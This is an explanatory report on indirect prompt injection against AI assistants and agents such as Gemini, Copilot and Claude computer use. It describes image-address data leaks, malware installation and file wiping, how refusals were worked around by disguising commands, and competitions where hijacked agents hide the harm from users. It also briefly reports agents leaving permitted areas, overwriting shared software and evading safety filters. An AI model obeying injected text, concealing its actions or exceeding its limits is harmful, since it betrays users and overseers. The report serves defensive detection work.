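Google renamed Bard as Gemini in 2024. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) says that Gemini's software recognises the addresses of external images and does not display the images. The software also replaces links that Google considers unsafe with a note that it has removed them.

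Outside tests support this. Tenable's *The Trifecta* found that Gemini no longer displayed images and links as it once had. Gemini sent links through a Google address, cut off suspicious output, and sometimes refused to answer when a prompt looked like an injection. Checkmarx, another security company, also described Gemini as protected against image leaks that need no click, but found that Microsoft's Copilot Chat was still open to them. Microsoft did not commit to a fix because it did not regard the behaviour as a vulnerability.

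Tenable's researchers then got data out of Gemini another way. They got Gemini to use its browsing tool to fetch a web page whose address contained the user's saved information and location. Gemini refused one early attempt, apparently because the request looked odd, but later attempts succeeded. Google has since blocked this method.

A reviewer would have to look for evidence in a different place, because the browsing tool made the request and it would not have appeared in the network log of the user's browser. The reply also needed no image or link, which removes two of the three signs in the table. The remaining sign was private text in an address, and only the people running Gemini could have seen it in time.

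The filter didn't protect every Google product either. In November 2025, Willison quoted a researcher who had found that Antigravity, Google's new programming tool, could leak data through image addresses. Google had told the researcher that it knew about the issue and classed it as intended behaviour.

### Trusted sites again, up to December 2026

Bard's policy included a trusted site that outsiders could use, and other companies' lists of trusted sites later had the same weakness. Salesforce, which makes software for sales teams, still listed a site whose registration had expired in the policy for its AI agents. In 2025, researchers at Noma Security registered the site and received customers' details there. In January 2026, PromptArmor showed that Superhuman, an email app, allowed images from a Google domain where anyone can set up a form to collect data. One malicious email could cause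 the app to send out the contents of dozens of others. On 21 April 2026, PromptArmor reported a similar leak through a Google form in OpenAI's Codex. The companies have fixed all three weaknesses.

SearchLeak used a trusted site in a different way. Copilot's policy allowed images from Bing, whose image search would fetch a picture from any address it received. The victim's browser contacted only Bing, and Bing's servers passed the data on to the attacker. Bing's main site had also been on the short list of allowed sites that protected Bing Chat in 2023. Such a list helps only if nobody can use its sites to pass data on, which is hard to establish for a site as large as Bing or Google.

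Sometimes the image that leaks the data is in an email rather than the chat window. In May 2026, Willison linked to a demonstration in which Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent for office work, sent its own user emails containing images without asking for approval. Data leaked when the user opened one of the emails. Someone reviewing only the conversation with the agent would have seen a harmless-looking message to the user's own inbox and no outgoing data.

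The newest case is ReLeak, a set of three attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot that Cato AI Labs disclosed on 3 December 2026. An attacker sends an email with hidden instructions, which the victim doesn't have to open. When the victim later asks Copilot an ordinary question, Copilot retrieves the email while looking for an answer and follows the instructions. In one attack, according to Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026), Copilot puts data into an image address and the browser sends it to the attacker through Bing. The other two use a link to a saved file and a piece of code.

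Microsoft fixed the flaws behind the three ReLeak attacks on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November, and Cato knows of no real use of the attacks, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026). ReLeak was research, like the demonstrations of 2023, although the headline of Fadilpašić's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026) calls it a "campaign". The same team had exposed a similar flaw a year earlier, and Faisal's *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (2026) quotes the team as saying that "too little progress has been made."

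An unread email also makes the review harder. In 2023 the user could at least say which page or document had been open. A ReLeak victim never saw the message that caused the leak, so an investigator would need a record of what Copilot had retrieved to identify that message.

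## Claude computer use in October 2024: a web page that had malware downloaded and run

In the attacks on Bing Chat and Bard, the chatbot only wrote text, and the harm came through the user's click or the browser's request for an image. In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a whole computer. Within days, Johann Rehberger used a web page to get it to install malware, and a researcher at the security company HiddenLayer used a document to get it to delete every file on its machine.

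### What Anthropic released

Computer use was a public beta, a test version open to outside developers. According to Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model*, Claude looked at a screenshot, counted how many pixels it had to move the cursor to reach the right spot, and then clicked or typed. It used further screenshots to follow what happened.

*Indirect Prompt Injection of Claude Computer Use* (Martin, 2024) describes the sample setup that Anthropic supplied, a Linux computer running in a container, which is a closed-off environment inside a real machine. The user typed requests on the left of the screen and could watch the Linux desktop on the right. Claude could also run commands directly, without using the mouse.

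A user who kept watching could therefore see most of what the agent did, but people use an agent like this partly so they can do other things.

The agent was still clumsy. It completed 14.9% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of computer use on which people usually score 70 to 75%. While Anthropic was recording its launch demonstrations, Claude accidentally stopped one of the recordings, and another time it left a coding task to look at photos of Yellowstone National Park. Neither lapse was caused by an attack, so a reviewer in 2024 who saw the agent wander off its task could not tell from that alone whether it had been hijacked.

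Claude saw the screen as a series of screenshots, so it could also miss a notification that appeared only briefly. It might have missed a security warning this way, and a reviewer who replayed the same screenshots would miss it too.

Anthropic foresaw indirect prompt injection. The company warned at launch that Claude might encounter injected text on screen, and Willison points out that the documentation for the sample setup specifically mentioned the danger. It also advised precautions such as isolating the machine and having a person approve important actions. Anthropic released the feature anyway, arguing that it would be better to find the safety problems now than to add computer use later to a much more capable model.

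### From the page to a running program

Rehberger prepared a program that connects to a server under his control and runs the commands it receives. He put the program on a website and wrote a page with one plain, fully visible sentence asking the computer to download this "support tool" and launch it. Claude opened the page, downloaded the program and ran it.

Embrace The Red's account makes it possible to separate the session into six actions.

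| Action | Sign | Observation point | Would stopping here have prevented the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude opens the page | A request addressed to the computer instead of a human reader | The content read | Yes |
| It clicks the link and downloads the file | A download that the user did not ask for | The agent's actions; the machine and network | Yes, because the program never reaches the machine |
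| It searches for the file | A command to find something the user never mentioned | The agent's actions | Yes, though the file stays on the disk |
| It makes the file executable | A change of permissions on a file that has just come from the internet | The agent's actions; the machine | Yes, and this is the last chance before the launch |
| It runs the file | An unknown program starts | The agent's actions; the machine | Only if something blocks the command before it takes effect |
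| The machine connects to Rehberger's server | A new connection to an unfamiliar server | The machine and network | Partly, because the attacker loses control but the program is already running |

The harm begins when the program starts, because the attacker's code is then running on the machine. Four of the six actions come before that point, so a defender had far more warning than in the image-address leaks, where the harm came a split second after the first visible sign.

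Claude added two of those four actions itself, since the page mentioned only downloading and launching. When Claude couldn't find the file in the downloads folder, it ran a command to search for it, then changed the permissions so that Linux would allow the file to run. Anthropic had seen during development that the model would correct itself and try again when it met an obstacle. That is useful in an assistant, but here it helped the attacker, much as Bing Chat had by coming up with the browser update itself. An investigator who compares the injected text with the agent's log should expect the log to include steps that aren't in the text.

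The change of permissions is probably the best early sign. It appears in the log as a readable command with one obvious purpose, to let a file run as a program. The search for the file is much weaker evidence, because agents often lose track of files. The download is harder to interpret because Claude did it with the mouse. The record of a click may contain little more than a screen position, so the reviewer needs the matching screenshot to know what Claude clicked on.

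Claude also switched tools, downloading the file in the browser and launching it from the command line. A monitor that covered only one of these tools would have missed the step taken in the other.

The malware's connection to an outside server came too late to prevent the harm, but it was the sign an employer's security staff were most likely to notice, because many companies already look for such connections. The program encrypted the connection, so a network monitor would have shown only its destination, as with the image leaks.

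Few details of this case were there only because it was a demonstration. Rehberger didn't need a success message because the proof appeared on his own server. A real attacker would leave the word "demo" out of the file's name, but the other signs in the table would remain. Those signs are specific to downloading the malware, however. According to Embrace The Red, Claude could also have written and compiled the malware itself, and then there would have been no download to notice.

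### Claude's objections

Rehberger first tried pages with instructions for Claude to fetch the file from the command line. Claude did run a command because of a page's instructions, but it would not download the program that way, objecting that the address was untrusted and the action could be dangerous. When the page instead contained a plain, conversational request for the file, Claude clicked the link.

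Both requests came from the same untrusted source and would have put the same program on the machine. Claude objected to the method but not to taking orders from a web page, so its objections gave no protection once the page no longer specified a method.

In a similar test by HiddenLayer, the user asked Claude to open a PDF of setup instructions and carry them out. The PDF also contained a command to delete every file on the system. Claude recognised the command as dangerous and stopped. Martin then disguised it, and Claude was still reluctant. The user's request stayed the same throughout, but after a further change to the document, Claude ran the command and wiped the file system.

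Martin attributes the first refusal to two separate judgements by Claude, that the instruction was dangerous and that it shouldn't carry out dangerous instructions here. The changes to the document addressed these judgements one at a time.

An objection from the agent is a useful warning sign because it comes before the harm and the user can read it in plain language in the chat. But agents also object fairly often in ordinary use, for instance when someone wants a program from a little-known site. An objection suggests a hijack when the agent refuses to do something the user didn't ask for. If the user asked to see a web page and Claude replies that it won't download a file, the idea of downloading a file must have come from somewhere else, most likely the page.

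It is more worrying if the agent objects and then complies, and the reviewer should check what changed in between. If the user explained why the download was safe, the agent was doing its job. If the user said nothing and the reassurance came from a page or document, that is strong evidence of a hijack. A disguised command can itself be a warning sign, since someone writing a legitimate setup guide has little reason to hide what its commands do.

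A refusal in the log is not enough reason to close a case. It is good evidence that injected text reached the agent, and the same text may still be on the page or in the document. The reviewer should read the rest of the log to see whether the agent later did what it had refused to do in another way, and should check other sessions that opened the same material, since another user's agent may not have refused.

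Claude objected while the two researchers were still developing their attacks, but a victim who met only the final page or document would probably have seen it get straight to work, so the absence of an objection means very little. Rehberger and Martin could practise on their own copies, and so could a criminal. The failed attempts would then be in the attacker's own sessions, where the company that runs the model might be the only other party able to see them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 says that real attackers run a greater risk of detection with each attempt, which is true if they have to practise on the victim's system.

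### What the user had asked for

In Rehberger's demonstration, Claude's task was to open a web page. That task doesn't require running a program, so launching one was a clear deviation, as were the steps leading up to it. A reviewer can see this without knowing that the program was malware.

In Martin's test, the user told Claude to set up software by following the instructions in a file. That request authorizes Claude to run commands, including some the user has never seen, and gives the document a kind of authority. An agent that never followed instructions in documents would be safe from this attack, but it couldn't do what the user wanted.

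How suspicious a program launch is depends heavily on what the user asked for, as some invented figures show. Suppose an agent launches a newly downloaded program in one of every 10,000 ordinary sessions in which the user asks to see a page, and in half of those in which the user asks it to install software. Suppose also that every malware hijack includes such a launch. The launch is then 10,000 times as likely in a hijack as in an ordinary session when the user asked to see a page, but only twice as likely when the user asked for an installation. A reviewer who sees a launch after an installation request therefore has almost no evidence of a hijack.

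The user's request in Martin's test covered running commands to set up software, but not deleting the whole system. For a request like this, a reviewer has to check what each command would do and whether that serves the user's goal. This was easy for the undisguised command, but a less drastic one could be very hard to judge, such as a command that installs one extra program along with several legitimate ones.

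The AI Now Institute described a related problem in a 2026 brief. When people ask AI agents to check whether third-party code is safe to use, text injected into that code can take over the agent. Here too, the user has deliberately sent the agent to the dangerous material, so opening a suspicious file is not a warning sign.

### How current agents fare

Anthropic has since used simulated web pages to train Claude to resist injected text, and it scans what Claude reads for suspicious instructions. In late 2025, it published tests of Claude's browser extension in which an automated attacker combined techniques already known to work and had 100 attempts in each test environment. With Claude Opus 4.5, 8.0% of the attacks succeeded against the model alone, 7.6% with the original safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. Anthropic said that even a 1% rate was a meaningful risk.

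The same model looks much weaker in another test. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the security firm Gray Swan found that a strong attack had a 4.7% success rate with one attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. The 1.4% is the share of all attempts that succeeded, while the 63% is the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds.

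The 63% success rate within 100 attempts also cannot be calculated from the 4.7% rate for a single attempt. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the attacker would succeed within 100 attempts 99% of the time, because 1 − 0.953¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99. The measured rate is far lower, probably because the attack fails in some scenarios however often the attacker tries, and succeeds within a few attempts in others.

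Reported success rates for prompt injection against agents that control a desktop, as in Rehberger's demonstration, have changed a great deal in 2026. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February system card for Claude Opus 4.6 showed that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. The attacker succeeded at least once within 200 attempts in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In September, Anthropic reported two successes in 2,800 attempts against Claude Fable 5.1.

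The September test had 14 scenarios with 200 attempts at each. The February percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14, so Anthropic may have used the same scenarios. If it did, the number of scenarios broken without safeguards fell from 11 to 2 in seven months. The attacker may also have changed, and a different attacker can make a very large difference, as the other results for Fable 5.1 show. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, with the number of scenarios broken at least once in brackets.

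| What the agent was using | Attempts per scenario | Without injection safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A desktop | 200 | 0.07% (2 of 14) | 0.07% (2 of 14) |
| A browser | 10 | 2.64% (10 of 110) | 0% (0 of 110) |
| Coding tools, older attacker | 200 | 9.26% (31 of 40) | 2.05% (18 of 40) |
| Coding tools, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87% (38 of 40) | 12.80% (36 of 40) |

The two coding rows use the same 40 scenarios. Gray Swan trained the second attacker for longer and on more varied attacks, and the success rate without safeguards rose about sixfold. Anthropic regards this as a stress test because the attacker trained on the test scenarios, and real attackers seldom know their target so well. The attacks in the browser test came from earlier tests on Claude Opus 4.7. The safeguards in the desktop and coding tests were *probes*, which check incoming material before the model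 acts on it. The browser test added a classifier that can block the agent's actions.

Fable 5.1 did not answer every request in these tests. When a safety filter flags a request that seems to involve hacking, the service passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Every success by the stronger coding attacker came through Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered led to a hijack. The percentages therefore describe the service more than Fable 5.1 itself. Someone investigating a real hijack should find out which model was answering, because it may not be the one the customer selected.

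Even if the 110 browser scenarios were a random sample of real situations, the zero in that row would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true failure rate of up to about 2.7%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a caution about its alignment tests that also applies here: "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 later in September. The model's *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) says it matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test reported, but is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) adds that the model is much less likely than recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse. Deleting a file system would be one such action.

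TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* covers a 3 August 2026 update to the GPT-5.6 system card, with results from tests OpenAI designed itself. Indirect attacks succeeded on average 3.77% of the time against the Sol version, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. Direct attacks by OpenAI's automated attacker succeeded against Sol only about 0.05% of the time. This suggests that a model can resist hostile users very well and still be noticeably easier to hijack through a web page or an email.

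Google's own figures are older. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), from Google DeepMind, tested an automated attacker that needs no knowledge of how the model works. It keeps only the attempts that look promising and tries again. SecurityWeek reports that in an email scenario, the attacker's success rate fell from 99.8% against Gemini 2.0 to 53.6% against Gemini 2.5.

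Outside tests cover newer Gemini models. In the Gray Swan results that Anthropic published in September 2026, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the lowest rate for any model not made by Anthropic. Most of the others were between 24% and 53%, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 was at 1.0%. PromptArmor says its *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark built around long office tasks, is the only known benchmark on which attacks have worked against Gemini 4 Carbon.

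These numbers are not a reliable way to rank the companies, because figures from the same benchmark can differ even for one model. The Decoder reported that Opus 5 scored 2.0% on the Gray Swan test after 15 attempts. The system card for Fable 5.1 lists 4.8% for Opus 5, after Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the results it reports. The companies' models were also tested under different conditions. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without safeguards specific to prompt injection, but it reached other companies' models through their public services, which may include such safeguards.

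A fair comparison would need the same tasks, attacker, number of attempts, safeguards and way of counting successes. OpenAI's 3.77% and Anthropic's 0.07% have hardly any of these in common, so they can't show that one company's agent is fifty times safer than the other's.

These rates also can't establish whether a particular session was hijacked. They measure how often an attack works once an agent encounters it, not how often agents encounter attacks. Even a low rate doesn't rule out a hijack in a suspicious session, because an attacker can send the same email to many inboxes. If a thousand agents read it, a success rate of 1.4% means about 14 would follow its instructions.

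## How the warning signs changed as assistants gained tools

In the roughly twenty months between the Bing Chat scams and the malware demonstration, assistants went from writing replies to operating computers. The table compares the four main cases and measures time in replies and actions, because a person or a program could have stepped in at each one.

| Case | What the user could see | What the provider or display software could see | What the machine or network could see | From exposure to harm | Human act needed? |
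|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat phishing, by March 2023 | A personal question, a pitch, a link with an address to check | The page text and the whole conversation | Nothing unusual until the click, then a visit to an unfamiliar site | Several replies | Yes, a click and sometimes a password |
| Bing Chat image leak, April 2023 | An image nobody had asked for, once the data had gone | The page text, and an encoded summary in the image's address | A request to an unfamiliar site | Two turns, by the researcher's choice, then a split second | No |
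| Bard image leak, September 2023 | An unrequested image and a missing answer, once the data had gone | The document text, and the user's own words in the image's address | A request to a Google domain | One reply | No |
| Claude computer use, October 2024 | Most steps, for a user who kept watching | The page, the clicks and the commands | A download, a change of permissions, a new program, a new connection | Three actions between opening the page and launching the program | No |

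Four staged cases are weak evidence for a trend. Rehberger staged three of them, and someone else might have chosen attacks that left different signs. The products also differed in ways other than their tools. The table suggests four changes, and newer tests help check whether they hold more generally.

### The human step disappeared

Only the phishing attack depended on the victim's help. The other three required just an ordinary task, such as asking about a document or having the agent open a web page, so the task could not serve as a warning.

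More powerful tools are only part of the explanation. Both image leaks needed only an ordinary chat window, so a reviewer can't assume that the victim of an attack through a simple chatbot must have clicked on something.

Once attacks no longer needed the user to act, warning signs on the screen became much less useful for preventing harm. An odd question from Bing Chat could have stopped a victim from clicking, but an odd image in Bard appeared only after the harm was done. Claude's user could still have stopped the agent after the download, but people who give an agent a job often read only its final reply.

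### What users can learn from the final reply

The best evidence on this comes from a public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran in late 2025. Its central question, according to Dziemian (2026) in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, was whether attackers can hijack an agent without the user noticing. For an attack to count, the agent normally had to carry out a particular harmful action and give a final reply that contained no clue that it had done so.

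Of the 41 scenarios, 18 involved agents with tools for jobs such as shopping, finance or running a smart home, 15 involved coding agents, and 8 involved computer-use agents. In each scenario, participants could plant text in one place, such as a product review or a code comment.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, the paper on the competition, gives an example in which a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. One email is fake marketing that contains injected text. If the attack works, the agent marks a message about a critical deadline as read and leaves it out of the summary. The user gets a plausible list and would have to check the inbox to find out what was missing.

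Two judges decided whether an attack had succeeded. A program checked the agent's actions against the intended harm. A language model then scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, and the reply had to score above 7 on each. The criteria always included concealment and sometimes included whether the agent had misled the user about what it did.

The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, of which 8,648 (about 3%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organisers compared models on 37 of the scenarios. Participants found a working attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 and on Opus 4.5 in 13. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a summary by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, notes that more capable models were not always harder to hijack.

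These rates count only attempts in which the agent both obeyed the injected text and hid it. A reviewer would find it more useful to know how often the reply looked clean after the agent had done the harm. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and passed both judges in about 53% of those cases, which gives its overall rate of about 8.5%. Among attempts where the agent did the harm, Claude Haiku 4.5 passed both judges about 42% of the time and Opus 4.5 about 24%.

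So "You'd Never Know" is too strong. When Opus 4.5 took the harmful action, its reply failed the judges' standard about three times in four, even though the attackers were trying to keep the reply clean. Final replies are still worth reading, but a clean one is weak evidence that nothing harmful happened. Any clue in the reply also comes after the action, so it might help someone find the email about the deadline but can't recover money the agent has already sent.

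The shares could be too high or too low. Participants saw each reply before deciding whether to submit it for judging, so many runs in which the agent exposed the attack probably never reached the judges. That would make concealment look more common than it was. But a reply can fail a strict standard because of one passing remark, which a busy person might easily skip. A language model judged the replies, and real users may notice much less than it did.

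Several other features of the design affect the results:

- Participants could read the whole conversation before writing their text, and they knew exactly which action the agent had to take. Real attackers seldom know this much, so the paper treats its rates as an upper bound for attacks within a single turn.
- Ten of the 13 models ran without extended reasoning, the working-out that a model can do before it answers. It may help a little. When the researchers later reran a set of successful attacks on Kimi K2, 30% worked with reasoning and 35% without. But Gemini 2.5 Pro had reasoning switched on and still did worst.
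- Nine scenarios used only one judge. Seven of those checked the action but not the reply, so some of the 8,648 successes may have left obvious clues.
- The organisers asked companies to turn off their separate filters, which might have blocked some of the attacks in a finished product.

### Later rounds of the competition

The competition has become a regular event. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from Reflection, which makes openly available models, lists further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August.

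Anthropic used material from the first-quarter round in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5. The test had 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks chosen because they tended to work on several models. Every model used extended reasoning. According to Anthropic, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 16.5% against Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The smaller related models Terra and Luna had higher rates, at 30.4% and 43.9%.

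Attacks still worked on models that could reason first, although much less often on some than on others. These figures don't separate replies that revealed the hijack from replies that didn't, so they can't be used to judge whether newer models have become better or worse at telling the user what happened. A model that was hijacked half as often but never revealed it would score better, even though its users would be less likely to find out about any given hijack.

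The latest round, IPI Black, addresses one weakness of the first. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that it offered $300,000 in prizes, with new scenarios each week until 2 November. The models on the public platform have their safeguards switched on. Reflection, one of the sponsors, says participants attack agents inside the kind of software that companies use to run them. Results from this setup would better reflect what a customer faces than tests on a bare model would.

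### A finished task is not reassuring

A user might also become suspicious if the assistant failed to do what they asked. Bard's reply, for example, contained an image but no proper answer. Readers can use Reflection's report to check how reliable this sign is, because the company graded whether the agent completed the user's task separately from whether it carried out the attacker's.

In one set of tests, an openly available model called Inkling 1T followed the injected text in 45.4% of attacked sessions. It completed the user's task in 75.0% of attacked sessions, compared with 76.7% of sessions without an attack. The two rates for attacked sessions add up to 120.4%, so the model must have done both in at least 20.4% of them. Users therefore still got what they had asked for in at least about 45% of the hijacked sessions.

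In the company's other set of tests, Inkling completed 83.5% of tasks normally but only 51.2% under attack, so an unfinished task would have been a fairly common warning sign there. The two sets may differ because some tasks leave more room than others for carrying out the attacker's request as well. Both sets used the same fixed message, which asked for the attacker's goal to come first. An attacker who wanted to stay hidden could presumably write a message that is harder to notice from its effects.

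### More traces for software to read

The evidence in the phishing case was in the meaning of the conversation, so software would have had to judge whether a friendly question about someone's name was out of place. The image leaks could be checked more mechanically, by comparing a web address with the chat. Claude's session left commands that a program could read line by line.

The competition suggests that this holds well beyond one demonstration. In 39 of the 41 scenarios, an ordinary program could check for the harm by matching the agent's actions against a pattern. But the organisers knew which pattern to look for because they had chosen the harm, whereas a defender with the same record doesn't know which line matters. In the email example, the relevant line shows only that the agent marked a message as read. To see the problem, the defender would have to know what the message was about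 and what the user wanted.

Users can't easily check an agent's traces for warning signs themselves. Many products show a history of the agent's actions, but *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* argues that these histories are too long and complicated for people to inspect effectively. The same is true of the model's written reasoning, where a product shows it. The additional traces therefore mainly help those who have software to read them.

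The record can also have gaps. For example, it might not include Claude's mouse click on the download. Once an attacker's program is running, it may be able to change or delete logs on the same machine, so a copy kept elsewhere is better evidence.

### The time to step in

In the Bing Chat scam, the user had several replies in which to become suspicious. In the image leaks, almost no time passed between the first sign on the screen and the harm. The gap grew again with Claude, which took three actions before the launch.

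Some of that extra time was luck, since the agent might not have had to search for the file in another run. HiddenLayer's test on the same agent left much less time, because a single command could wipe the file system. In the competition's email scenario, the agent only had to mark one message as read and leave it out of a summary.

Giving an assistant a computer therefore doesn't by itself create more time to step in. The time available depends on how many steps the harm takes. Installing a program usually takes several, while deleting a folder or sending an email can take one. A reviewer should count the steps in each case rather than assume agents are slow.

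The extra time also helps software more than people. In the competition, the agent did all its work in one turn, sometimes over several rounds of actions, before the user got a reply. Claude's user could watch the desktop, but could easily miss three actions while reading another window. A program that checks each action before it takes effect has the same chance to stop the first as the third.

### More ordinary activity that looks the same

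In 2023, a search assistant had almost no legitimate reason to ask for a card number or copy a user's words into an image address. People ask agents to download files, change permissions and run commands for legitimate reasons. Although the malware case had many warning signs, each also appears in ordinary work.

The hijack in Rehberger's demonstration was still easy to spot, since the user had only asked to see a web page. The competition's organisers chose harmful actions closer to the agent's job. They had attackers try to make a coding agent insert a backdoor, a hidden way into a program, while it was fixing a bug. The user wanted the agent to edit code, so an edit alone isn't a warning sign. The organisers didn't vary how closely the harmful action resembled the task, so their results can't show how much the resemblance helps an attacker.

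Agents also do alarming things when nobody has attacked them. Gray Swan tested Reflection's model Beam in situations that encouraged harmful shortcuts. When Beam could finish a security exercise only by leaving the permitted area, it did so in four of five runs. In three of five, it overwrote a shared store of software because that was the only way to continue. Yet in another five runs, it never followed an instruction to send out data that had been placed in documentation it fetched. An investigator who found the overwritten software might well wrongly blame injected text.

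Five runs are very few, and the situations were designed to make misbehaviour tempting. Such behaviour appears much rarer in ordinary work at Anthropic. The company's internal monitoring of Opus 5 found that the model occasionally tried to get around safety filters or network restrictions and, more rarely, to get into a service illegitimately. In each case, it was trying to finish the user's task. These attempts occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, and real hijacks may be even rarer.

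Some warning signs still don't resemble normal assistant behavior. An image address containing the user's own words, when nobody requested an image, would be as strange today as it was in Bard.

### Which signs were lost, gained or moved

Only the signs of persuasion truly disappeared. The Bing Chat attacks needed the user to act, so the hijacked assistant flattered users, hurried them and made them offers, which a careful person could notice. An attacker who doesn't need the user to do anything has no reason to make the assistant say anything unusual. A well-made attack of this newer kind therefore produces no signs of persuasion for an observer to find.

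Private text in a web address remained much the same warning sign, but it moved to where the user could not look for it. In the phishing demonstration, the victim could have found their name in the link's address before clicking. In the image leaks, only the provider or the display software could check the address in time, and in Tenable's later attack on Gemini, only Google could.

A victim of the Bing Chat scam could describe most of what mattered from memory, but someone whose agent was hijacked may remember only a normal request and a normal answer. A review of a suspected agent hijack should therefore start with the provider's records and the machine's logs. If the user noticed nothing, that is very weak evidence that there was no hijack.

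As assistants gained tools, the provider still received the injected text before the harm in all four cases. Whether the user could see it depended on the attacker. The Bing Chat pages hid it, while the page that hijacked Claude displayed it openly.

An employer's security staff gained the most warning signs. In the 2023 cases they could have seen little more than a visit to a website, but the malware case left a new file, a new program and an outside connection. They get these signs only when the harm reaches a machine they manage. If the agent does the same work on a provider's computers, they may have nothing to examine.

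Providers can also look for signs across many sessions, which no single user can do. One participant in the competition wrote 63 nearly identical attacks, which together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. If a real attacker reused text this freely, a provider might see the same instructions to an AI system appear in unrelated sessions. That could expose the attack even if every affected user had received a normal reply.

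## Checking the text that the assistant reads

The earliest place to look for an attack is the incoming content, which a program can check before the assistant reads it. An alert at this point indicates an attempted hijack, but not whether it succeeded.

### How the checks work

Developers have four main ways to check incoming text, and they often combine them.

The simplest check is a *phrase list*. A program searches each page for wording common in attacks, such as an order to disregard earlier instructions. This takes little enough computation to use on enormous collections. Khodayari and colleagues used it to search the web for injected text because running a model over more than a billion pages would have cost too much. But an attacker can choose other words. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that pattern-based checks catch nearly all attacks that openly override earlier instructions,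 but only about 35% to 45% of those that read like ordinary requests.

A *trained classifier* is a small model that learns from examples of attacks and harmless text, then scores each new text. The operator chooses a threshold and blocks anything that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more attacks but causes more false alarms. A classifier can recognise wording that nobody thought to put on a list. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, points out that adding a classifier requires no change to the agent or its model.

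Developers can also ask a second language model to judge whether a page contains an attack. This can help even though the assistant's own model has read the same page, because models often obey text that they would recognise as an attack if asked. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models as both assistant and judge. In 74% of the cases where a model followed injected text during a task, the same model flagged the page when its only job was to look for attacks.

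The remaining method compares what a page shows people with what it gives machines. Murray (2025), in *PhantomLint*, describes a tool that does this in several steps:

1. It extracts the text and looks for passages with suspicious wording.
2. It takes a picture of the part of the page where each passage should appear.
3. It uses text recognition to read the picture.
4. It raises an alert if the suspicious words are in the extracted text but missing from the picture.

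The tool doesn't depend on how the author hid the words, which could be white, tiny or off the edge of the page. *CrackedPDFs* (2026) mentions a less obvious trick, a font altered so that the letters on screen differ from the characters that software extracts. Murray's tool caught a version of this in which the font displayed every letter as a blank.

### Most phrase matches were false

Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 phrases. They added results from two search engines for internet-connected machines, for a total of 31,206 matches, and confirmed 15,387 of these as instructions to an AI system.

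That total makes phrase lists look more accurate than they are on ordinary pages, because nearly all the matches from the two search engines were real. Among the 1.2 billion addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, 12,075 of 27,860 matches (43%) were real. The rest were false, typically because the phrase appeared in a tutorial, a code sample or a news article about prompt injection.

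Even the 43% includes matches that the researchers didn't review. Servers send technical information called *headers* ahead of each page, and the researchers accepted every match in a header as real. Headers account for 5,408 of the confirmed cases in Common Crawl. Of the remaining 22,452 matches, only about 30% were real.

A real instruction to an AI system isn't necessarily malicious, either. Of all the confirmed cases, Khodayari and colleagues classed 4,093 as attempts to protect personal information or copyrighted material, and 3,096 as attempts to expose bots. The largest group, with 8,894 cases, tried to disrupt AI systems, mostly by making them produce nonsense. Only 13 tried to extract data. (Some cases belong to more than one group.)

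Google searched Common Crawl in a similar way and published the results in April 2026. Most of the simple phrase matches were harmless, and many came from teaching material. Google then had Gemini judge whether each suspicious text belonged on its page, and people reviewed the results. Many of the real cases were pranks or attempts to get AI assistants to recommend a business. Others were meant to improve summaries or keep AI systems away. Google found few attempts to steal data or destroy files, and those were crude.

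Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no counts, so the starting number could have been very small.

False alarms were even more common in a live product. Chen and colleagues started with about 1.09 million distinct pages that a browser agent had read and a classifier or a set of phrase patterns had flagged. Three models judged each page twice, and the researchers kept the 5.3% of pages that received at least four yes answers out of six. The classifier alone had flagged about 603,000 pages before duplicates were removed. Even if it had found every real case, roughly nine in ten of its alerts would have been false.

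### A few templates cover most known cases

Many of the injected instructions on the web are near copies of each other. Khodayari and colleagues sorted the confirmed cases into 363 templates, and 54 of those templates covered 95% of the cases. A fairly short list of templates could therefore catch most of the cases in this survey.

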